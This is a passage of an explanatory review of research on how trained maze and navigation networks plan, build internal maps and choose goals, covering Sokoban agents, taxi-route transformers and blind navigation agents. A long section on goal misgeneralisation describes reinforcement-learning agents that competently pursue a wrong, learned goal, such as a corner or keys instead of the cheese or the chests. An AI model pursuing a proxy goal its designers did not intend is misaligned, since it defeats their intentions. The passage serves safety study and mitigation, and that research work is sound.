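A simpler test used zigzag corridors, where the route is long but obvious. The agent solved corridors up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, regardless of how many thinking steps it had. The later study found that it failed because activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic and leave the network stuck on a wrong route. The learned procedure works beyond the training size, but only within a limited range. DT-Net's simpler rule generalised much further in tree mazes.

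Some evidence suggests that the result does not depend on a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension filters in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in versions with one or nine layers, and preliminary evidence of them in a network with no memory between moves. In that network, the plan formed layer by layer within a single move, and interventions could change the agent's route. The three studies are not entirely independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had earlier examined the maze network at FAR AI, co-authored all of them.

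All of these networks process the grid with local filters and keep separate numbers for each square, which makes it easy to store a direction at one square and pass it to the next. Sokoban also has clear places to start a search from both ends. A transformer that reads a maze as text has no built-in grid, and a first-person agent would have to discover the layout before it could plan a route through it. The studies show that model-free training can produce this kind of planning, but not how often it does so in other networks or in ordinary mazes.

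## Internal maps and whether networks plan with them

A network that finds its way may contain three kinds of information. A *map* records which places connect to which, a *position* is the network's current place on that map, and a *route* is a sequence of moves from there to the goal. The Sokoban-playing DRC agent receives the layout and its position at every step, and its activations contain routes. Researchers have found maps in several other networks. Maps are weaker evidence of planning than routes, because an agent can have a perfect map and still choose its moves by a heuristic.

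### A map without a plan

Suppose an agent has a complete map of the ten-cell tree maze, its own position and the location of the exit at J:

```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
F---G---H---I---J
```

At each step, the agent looks up which neighbouring cells are open and moves to the one closest to J in a straight line. This rule produces the shortest route from any cell in the bottom row, but it fails from A. If cells are one unit apart, B is 3.2 units from J and F is 4, so the agent moves to B and then to C. The only way out of C is back to B, where the rule sends the agent to C again. It never reaches J, although its map contains everything a planner would need.

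An agent that correctly predicts the result of every move still needs a way to choose between moves. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, trained networks only to predict the final position, given a small maze and a sequence of random moves. On four-move sequences in unseen 3 × 3 mazes, an ordinary transformer was correct 97.9% of the time, and a network with a two-dimensional working memory was always correct. Potapov notes that the one-move version is not a navigation or planning task. Neither are the longer versions, because the dataset supplies the moves. To plan with such a predictor, something must also propose moves and compare their results, as the search program does in PLDM.

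*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network that appears to combine a map with a greedy rule. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to read a list of the links in a graph of up to ten nodes and write out a shortest path. It succeeded on 99.42% of test problems, all on unseen graphs. The first layer gives similar representations to links that are close together in the graph. The second layer attends to the links at the current node and those at the target, and the network picks the next node. The researchers also wrote a program that follows the same idea, always moving to the node whose link is closest to the target, and it found a shortest path 99.32% of the time. They saw no evidence of a traditional shortest-path algorithm in the network.

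This network would probably not make the mistake at A, because its distances reflect the links in the graph rather than straight lines. Its representation already contains much of what a planner would have to work out at A. The network still compares single steps rather than whole routes, and most of its failures occur when several routes are almost equally long.

### Agents that navigate without vision

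These two networks receive the layout as input, but an agent in an unfamiliar building has to build any map it uses. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents that could not see would build such maps in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent received the coordinates of its goal and a running measurement of its own position and heading, and it could find walls only by bumping into them.

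After reinforcement learning, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in new buildings. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means taking the shortest path every time. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored only 46%, even with a hint about which direction to follow the wall.

The agents almost never succeeded without memory of earlier steps, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. This alone does not show that the memory holds a map, because the agents spent most of their time near walls and might have needed memory mainly to follow them.

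Wijmans and colleagues therefore waited until an agent had reached the goal, then copied its memory into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent had learned to use such memories. Its paths scored 85.0%, about 13 points higher than the paths of second agents that started with an empty memory. Copying the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same path worked no better than starting with an empty memory.

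A list of moves could help the second agent repeat the trip, but it would not explain why the agent left out detours, crossed areas that the first had never visited, and did equally well on the way back from the goal to the start. A similar test could show whether Li and Liu's agent stores a map or a list of moves.

In another test, the researchers trained a separate network to draw the floor plan near the agent's path from its memory. The drawings overlapped with the real plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings made from an untrained agent's memory. The maps are therefore rough, and some of their detail comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. The same test on agents with a depth camera was inconclusive, because the untrained agent's memory gave slightly better maps by this measure. An agent that can see the walls around it may not need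 to store them in as much detail.

There is less evidence that the agent's memory holds a route. Wijmans and colleagues could use this memory to predict the agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but their long-range predictions were no better than chance. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes could predict the DRC agent's box moves far in advance. The difference is not surprising, because an agent that finds walls by touch cannot work out a reliable long route in an unfamiliar house. The navigation experiments are therefore evidence that the agent learns a map, with a sensor supplying its position, but they do not show that it uses the map to plan.

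### Wall connections in maze-trained transformers

Transformers that read mazes as text can build a map without exploring, because the input lists every pair of connected cells. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained one network on mazes with forks and another on corridors without any. In the maze-trained network, linear probes could reconstruct most of the layout from the activations for a single token, the marker where the path begins. The probes worked best at the second of 12 layers. The corridor-trained network had no clear map of this kind.

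The maze-trained network's map and its solutions improved together during training, but the network still went through walls. On unseen 6 × 6 tree mazes, 99.2% of its paths reached the exit, but only 84.0% crossed no walls. On 7 × 7 mazes, which were larger than the fully connected mazes in training, the figures were 98.4% and 29.7%. The network was especially weak on the first move, which it got right 86.7% of the time at 6 × 6, compared with 99.2% for a random later step, where it usually just has to follow a corridor.

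Ivanitskiy and colleagues had only correlational evidence that the network used its map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether a network uses its map by changing the map. They trained two more transformers, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. To find the parts of the map, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

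In the input, a semicolon follows each pair of connected cells, and the first layer copies information about both cells to that semicolon. Terry has one feature for each possible connection. Stan represents each connection with two features, one that appears with every connection and one specific to that pair of cells.

The researchers then switched maze connections on or off in the networks' activations and checked whether the path changed to suit the altered maze. Both networks sometimes used a passage that existed only in their activations, so the map influences their moves. Adding passages worked better than removing them. In one of the networks, Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never worked.

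The removals failed because the researchers had to start from a maze with one more connection than any maze in Stan's training, and Stan could not solve such mazes even before the removal. Yet it could sometimes handle the same number of connections when the researchers added the extra one directly to its activations. In these cases, the longer input had caused the failure, and the network's method of choosing a path still worked.

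Spies and colleagues do not identify that method. Changing the map shows that a network uses it but not whether the network plans, because a network that searches and one that follows a greedy rule would both respond to a passage added to the map.

### Taxi routes and a distorted map

Another experiment seemed to show that networks can navigate very well without an accurate internal map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southeast". The networks never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest paths, one from slightly varied shortest paths and one from 91 million random walks.

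The city was the same in training and testing, so only the combinations of start and destination were new. Any map of the city would have to be stored in the weights, whereas the maze transformers built a new map from each input.

On new combinations, 96 to 99% of the routes were valid, and the first network found the shortest path 97% of the time. Almost every next move followed a real street, but Vafa and colleagues point out that this is a weak test of a network's internal map. In the ten-cell maze, B and G both allow only left and right moves, so a network that confused them would still make a legal next move. The mistake would show only later, because moving right twice leads from G to I but hits a wall from B.

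They therefore compared longer continuations. *Compression* measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination is also the same. *Distinction* measures whether it allows different continuations in different situations. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The random-walk network scored at least 0.99 for distinction but only 0.50 for compression, and the other two networks scored below 0.4 on both.

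The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

Detours caused further problems. When a program replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network was more robust, with 74% of its routes still valid when three quarters of its moves were replaced. That share fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal move the network rated lowest. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

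### An accurate map inside the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. To get a feature (a direction in the activations) that represents each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits to it and subtracted the overall average. By comparing activations with these features, they could read the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

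To check that the network uses this information, the researchers chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. When the network was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature and added the other's. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then made the move that was right for the other intersection. When they used the features of random intersections instead, it made that move in 8% of tests.

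They tested the streets separately by inserting an intersection's feature, giving the network a move, and checking which feature grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Probes on ordinary rides identified the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probes' training. Neither test recovers every street, but both results are hard to explain unless the network has a largely correct map.

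The network has to work out its position for itself, and it does so mainly by updating earlier estimates. When the researchers erased position information from the earlier steps of medium-length rides, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the six most recent positions restored it to 91.7%.

### A compass instead of a route

The network chooses its moves similarly to the agent with the straight-line rule. The feature for the current intersection favours legal moves. A second piece of information, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, represents the direction of the destination and favours moves towards it. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi drove that way.

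Without the compass, more than 99% of the network's moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

Neither mechanism compares possible routes. The researchers did not search specifically for stored routes, so the network might also contain some, but the two mechanisms can explain most of this behaviour without them. A compass also works well in Manhattan because the streets form a fairly regular grid with few dead ends.

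The random-walk network's routes are normally 3.7 times as long as the shortest path, because its training rides wandered too. The researchers found one direction in the network's activations that controls route length. Shifting the activations along it reduced the average to 1.26 times the shortest path, while 88.6% of rides still ended at the goal. Nearly direct routes on a street grid are therefore also weak evidence of planning.

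### Why the network makes illegal moves

If the map is accurate, something else must explain the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to how the network represents its position. Its activations have 1,600 dimensions but must represent more than 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation between the intersection features lies in only 244 dimensions. The features therefore overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The overlap does little harm when the signal for the true position is strong, but when that signal is weak, noise can activate the features of other intersections, and the network may choose a move that is legal at one of them but not at its actual position.

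Many such mix-ups have no visible effect. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so the network is more likely to confuse two of these, such as B and G, than two that allow different moves. It can then use its earlier positions to correct the error.

The test behind the distorted map used much longer rides than training did, with a typical distance from start to destination of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. An illegal move occurred in 8.5% of the test rides. More than half of these rides failed after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Only 0.1% of training situations came that late in a ride with that far left to go, and the position signal is especially weak in them. Changing only the destination, from a near one to a far one, weakened the signal in 86.5% of cases.

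Interventions support this explanation. Weakening the position signal and adding noise caused illegal moves in rides that had been going well. Removing the noise from failing rides cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The researchers also strengthened the correct position after every move and repeated all three of the earlier tests:

| Test | Without help | With the correct position strengthened |
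|---|---|---|
| Long trips without illegal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful trips with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This correction removed about two thirds of the failures on long trips, but most failures in the other two tests remained. The network can therefore use a better position signal. However, the correction relies on an outside program that always has the true position.

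### What the behavioural tests measured

The compression test was meant to detect whether a network treats two arrivals at the same intersection as the same situation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of arrivals, and in every pair the network had the right position both times. Yet 94 pairs failed because the network lost track of its position after leaving the intersection. When they kept the two arrivals fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore reflected the difficulty of the rest of the trip at least as much as the quality of the network's map.

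Detours also cause trouble indirectly. A single forced move disturbs the position signal only slightly, but a long series takes the taxi far from its destination along routes that were rare in training.

The control for the reconstructed map may have been misleading for a related reason. A random error changes one move and leaves the rest of the route correct, but a network that has lost track of its position can then make several moves that would fit a different part of the city. Those moves distort the reconstruction more than a single random error does.

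The earlier finding that the random-walk network is unreliable still stands. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered a map by its outputs, and this network still falls short by that definition. Their tests could not show whether the fault lay in the network's map or in how it represented its position. For this network, it was mostly the latter.

For the other two networks, internal analysis agrees much better with the behavioural tests:

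| Training rides | Intersections with a readable position | Next intersection identified | Complete set of legal moves identified | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° |
| Varied shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° |

Both networks trained on direct routes can track direction, but their internal maps are much weaker. Networks trained on random walks learn the layout better, probably because the walks cover streets and turns that efficient drivers avoid. Some of the difference may come from how the activations were read, since a trained probe could read positions in the shortest-path network far better than the averaged features could. But using that probe's directions to edit the position rarely changed the network's moves as intended. The shortest-path network therefore showed little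 sign of using an accurate map, even though it found the shortest path 97% of the time on familiar kinds of trips.

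## Competent navigation to the wrong goal

The taxi networks received their destination as part of the input. A maze agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has to learn its goal from rewards, and it can learn the wrong goal even if it is good at finding routes. The clearest examples of this *goal misgeneralisation* in mazes come from agents that learned to reach an object and were then placed in mazes where the object had moved.

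### The green-arrow maze

In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment to produce this failure on purpose. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The test would be a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. As with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' example, the training rewards fit two goals equally well, here "go to the end" and "go to the arrow". The test has three main outcomes:

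| Behaviour in the test maze | Skill | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets lost | Did not carry over | Unclear |
| It reaches the end | Carried over | As intended |
| It reaches the arrow | Carried over | Different from the intended one |

Hubinger was most concerned about the third outcome.

The proposed test changes both the size of the maze and the position of the arrow. If the agent got lost, the larger size might be the only reason, and the experiment would not help identify its goal. Moving only the arrow would be a cleaner test. The example also shows that "wrong" depends on what the designers intended. Someone who saw only the training mazes and the rewards could reasonably think the arrow was the goal.

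### Moving the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of this experiment. Their agent was a mouse that received a picture of the whole maze and a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes had no loops, and the agent trained on 100,000 of them. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed randomly at test time, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

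The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right. Going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later tested these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Those trained with a region of 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network trained with a 5 × 5 region reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes where this meant leaving the route to the corner, so its goal was only partly wrong.

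In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the old shape and the old colour. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem.

This preference for colour may be weak evidence about how networks generalise. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the task and found that they detected the goal through one colour channel of the image. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relied on the green channel could detect a yellow gem but not a pure red line. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different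 random seed could change the agent's preference.

### Why counting arrivals is misleading

Suppose an agent has learned to go to J in the ten-cell tree maze, because the cheese was always there:

```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
F---G---H---I---J
```

The test puts the cheese in a random cell other than A, where the agent starts. The agent passes through F, G, H and I on its way to J, so it gets the cheese in five of nine cases, or 56%, even though it ignores the cheese. Another agent might head for the cheese every time but get lost in four of nine cases. Both agents would score 56%, but the first has the wrong goal and the second lacks skill.

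The experimenter can distinguish the agents by recording where each one ends up, or by counting only the cases in which the cheese is off the route to J. When the cheese is at B, C, D or E, the first agent never gets it but always reaches J.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. An agent could still touch the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them even though they mostly ran past it.

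They also proposed a formal definition that compares two explanations of an agent's path:

```
p_agent(path)  = sum over goals R of  p(path | R) · prior(R)
p_device(path) = sum over rules d of  p(path | d) · prior(d)
```

p_agent is the probability of the path if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over all possible goals. p_device is the probability of the same path if the agent follows a fixed rule linking observations to moves, averaged over all such rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

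On a 20 × 20 grid, this method gave paths to the old goal location a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to the correct goal. Mostly random paths got 7%. The researchers generated these paths with simple programs, and their formula becomes impractical in large environments. It also describes only behaviour, so a program that follows stored directions to the corner would count as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and researchers disagree about whether goal misgeneralisation requires internal search.

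### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with a 5 × 5 region in detail. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory between moves. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, which they call the *decision square*.

To find out what influences the choice, they used logistic regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Three measurements were the most useful, and the network was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger:

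- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict that the agent reaches the cheese | 71.4% |
| All three measurements | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
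| Without the number of steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

Because of the walls, the straight-line distance to the cheese doesn't determine the length of the trip. In the ten-cell maze, C and E are both four steps from G, but in a straight line C is 1.4 units away and E is 3.2. An agent that compared routes by length would be equally willing to fetch cheese from either place, while one that responded to how close the cheese looks would be more willing to go to C. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

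The evidence that straight-line distance matters is fairly weak. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. It is also closely correlated with the number of steps (0.89), which makes their effects hard to separate. Its coefficient was positive (0.52) in a regression with six measurements but negative (−0.52) in the one with three. Mini and colleagues repeated the three-measurement regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. The coefficient for straight-line distance was zero or close to it in five networks and positive in one, while the coefficient for the number of steps was negative in all 13. The researchers are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

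### Attraction and search

The distance from the cheese to the corner has a much larger effect, which is harder to reconcile with a planner whose only goal is the cheese. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese depends on the route, not on the cheese's distance from the corner. But in training, the agent only ever found cheese near the corner, so it would make sense for the network to respond more strongly to cheese close to the corner.

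This is evidence against a single fixed goal, not against search. A network could search for routes to both the cheese and the corner, then choose between them using a learned preference for cheese near the corner. The effect of straight-line distance, if it is real, could also arise in a network that searches. Each convolution passes information only a short way across the picture, so distant cheese might be harder to connect to the agent's position.

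Simple attraction to the cheese can't be the whole explanation either. Always moving closer to the target leads into dead ends, as in the earlier example of the agent with a map and a straight-line rule. This network can follow winding corridors to the cheese, so it must take the layout into account, perhaps by internal search or by recognising patterns of corridors. Mini and colleagues looked for representations of the goal rather than of routes, so their experiments don't settle which it does. The evidence for planning in the Sokoban-playing network is much stronger because researchers could both observe its routes developing and alter them.

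One result from CoinRun is evidence against search that chooses moves by comparing estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The network's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, so an agent using this type of search would have stopped or turned back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got there. The part of the network that chose moves had apparently learned to go right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to treat the wall as the goal.

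### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by indicating where the cheese is, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but seem to carry some other information too.

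The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation. When they set one point in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked better for targets near the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was to take each step of the direct route to a target:

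```
score = (p₁ · p₂ · ... · pₜ)^(1/t)

pᵢ    probability of the correct move at step i
t     number of steps to the target
```

In 13 × 13 mazes, changing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If the agent took the correct step with probability 0.647 each time, it would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move or pause only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either intervention, so other parts of the network must also help the agent find the cheese.

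### Location or motive

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as part of the circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese. One objection is that a channel may represent only the cheese's location. Changing it would then be like moving a pin on someone's map, which changes where they go but not what they want.

To find cheese, a network needs information about its location, regardless of what determines whether the network pursues it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports probes on another maze network that detected whether there was cheese at one particular position. The probes were almost perfect at most layers, including the first, where the network had done very little processing. As in Sokoban, probes alone do not show whether the agent acts on this information.

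Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports the objection. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector while the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go to the cheese. If the vector represented how strongly the network pursues cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go there, but it did not. In other mazes, subtracting the vector worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. The researchers conclude that subtracting the vector probably hides the cheese at that location.

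They also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get closer to the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The vector could reflect how strongly the corner attracts the agent, or just how far up the open corridors reach.

Evidence of a motive would have to be more general. For example, an intervention might make the agent ignore cheese anywhere in the maze while probes could still read the cheese's location. The findings on the 11 channels do not meet this standard. They show that the network has a component that navigates to a marked location and that researchers can change which location is marked.

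### Agents with several targets

In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected. This looks much more like attraction to a visual cue than a plan for opening chests.

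A later project examined the internals of an agent trained in mazes where it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The test maze had four arms with one object in each and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

In this network, the same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels of activation, instead of each target having its own channels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The right amounts were hard to predict, and such large changes may not reflect how the network normally switches targets.

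A more informative intervention used values from the network's normal range. In some channels, negative activations marked the areas the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. When the experimenters set the activations for three arms to zero, the agent always went to the fourth, whatever objects the other three contained. This signal seems closer to a motive than the cheese channels do, because it affects whether the agent enters an area at all. But it could also be a record of where uncollected objects remain. The results come from one small network, so they may not apply to others.

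### Predicting and preventing the wrong goal

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 showed that goal misgeneralisation happens in trained maze agents. Later work has tried to predict which goals agents learn and to keep them from learning the wrong ones.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in 8 × 8 mazes. Most of them then had a second stage of training with a different target. The tests offered each agent a choice between two objects, with 276 different pairs in all. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent and predicted its choices from the difference:

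```
P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))
```

In 89.7% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were therefore quite consistent, even though training had never required a choice between two objects. This consistency does not show whether they planned, since an agent that simply responds more strongly to some shapes and colours would also be consistent.

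Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so the final task alone did not determine the agent's goal. Brown and Young could predict preferences fairly well from an agent's whole training history. But they trained only one agent for each sequence of tasks, and the earlier work on colour had shown that the random seed can matter.

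To prevent agents from learning the wrong goal, some of the training mazes must be ones where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many such mazes are needed. With ordinary training on randomly generated mazes, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else.

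Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner still earns at least 99% of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A program can look for high-regret mazes and use them more often in training. With every regret-based method they tested, agents learned the right goal when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the generated mazes, and some methods needed even fewer.

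The researchers prove that an ideal version of this training, which minimises the agent's regret in the worst possible mazes, prevents goal misgeneralisation. Real versions are less reliable because they usually have to estimate the best possible reward. In mazes, a program can calculate this reward exactly. With exact values, the strongest method worked even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. With estimates based on the agent's own best attempts, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well in mazes with few chests, so its estimated regret there was too low.

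If the cheese is in the corner of every generated maze, a program that selects from those mazes can help only if it also edits them and its edits can move the cheese. The designers do not need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but the rewards must be correct in the edited mazes too.

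## What reliable success in new mazes implies

A mouse that runs straight to the wrong corner has shown that it can find its way, but not how it does so. The same is true of a mouse that reaches the cheese. People who treat a high success rate in new mazes as evidence of planning usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. The test mazes were new in a way that matters.
2. Chance or exploration could not have reached the exit so quickly.
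3. No heuristic or set of stored values would have done as well.
4. Therefore the agent searches for a route internally.

This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if someone has overlooked an alternative or ruled one out too soon. A careful experiment can support the first two premises fairly well, but the third is much harder to defend.

### Tests that forgive wrong moves

A model that reliably solves mazes with new layouts can't be following memorised routes, but it could still be relying on a regularity in how the mazes are generated, such as the dead-end starts in DT-Net's training mazes.

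Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, called their first result weak evidence of generalisation for similar reasons. Their network, MACN, combines a memory with a planning module from an earlier design, the value iteration network, and receives only the part of the grid near the agent. On unseen grids with random obstacles, it reached the goal in 96.3% of attempts at 16 × 16 and 78.4% at 64 × 64. They noted that the test grids had the same dimensions as the training grids, the small grids allowed few combinations of obstacles, and some wrong moves still led to the goal.

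MACN's results on random graphs show that an agent can often reach the goal despite frequent errors if the test lets it recover from them. On graphs with 36 nodes, MACN had a test error of 0.28 but still reached the goal 89.4% of the time. Suppose an agent is ten steps from the goal, picks the right move 72% of the time, and otherwise takes one step back. It gains an average of 0.44 steps per move, so it arrives after about 23 moves on average. If one wrong move ended the attempt, it would succeed only 3.7% of the time (0.72¹⁰).

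Sokoban is closer to the second case, because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso points out on the podcast AXRP (2025). Success in Sokoban is therefore better evidence of looking ahead than success in a maze where the agent can always turn back.

The second premise also depends on the time limit. In the ten-cell tree maze, a wall follower can succeed within 13 moves using either hand, but only the right hand works within five. Chance is an unlikely explanation when the limit is tight and the route has many forks. An agent that guesses at ten two-way forks and never turns back has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. In path drawing, the network cannot wander through the maze, so exploration cannot explain its success.

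Khan and colleagues then built a harder test, in which the agent had to walk to the end of a tunnel, find it closed and come back. They trained the networks on tunnels 20 units long. A network with a memory but no planning module learned to turn round after 20 units, however long the tunnel was. MACN went to the end in tunnels of up to 330 units.

This shows that MACN does not count steps, but Khan and colleagues also conclude that it can plan in new environments. The agent could succeed with a simpler rule that needs only one bit of memory, which is to walk until there is a wall ahead, remember having seen it, and walk back. Their pictures of the memory fit this rule, since the memory's state changed sharply only when the agent saw the end of the tunnel and when it left. In this test, the first two premises are reasonable and the third is false.

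### Heuristics that look like planning

Psychologists have had the same problem with a task designed to separate planning from habit. In the *two-step task*, a person chooses between two options, each of which leads to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other one 30% of the time. The person then chooses again at that stage, where the chances of a reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

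Suppose the first option leads to its unusual second stage and the person gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the first option, whereas a planner switches to the second because it usually leads to the stage where the reward was.

The two strategies make different choices but earn about the same reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance on this task, so we cannot tell from a person's total reward whether they plan. Even the pattern of choices can be misleading. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a range of strategies and found conditions under which model-free ones looked model-based.

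A maze experiment has the same weakness if it records only success. To support the third premise, the experimenter has to write down what each rival method would do and choose mazes in which the methods make different moves.

### How much a result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows why the choice of test matters so much. Suppose an observer considers only two explanations, a planner and a local rule such as dead-end filling, and finds them equally likely at first. A test result changes the odds as follows:

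```
odds after = odds before × P(result | planner) / P(result | local rule)
```

The pass rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Test | Planner passes | Local rule passes | Probability of planner after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tree mazes | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Loops, shortest route required | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

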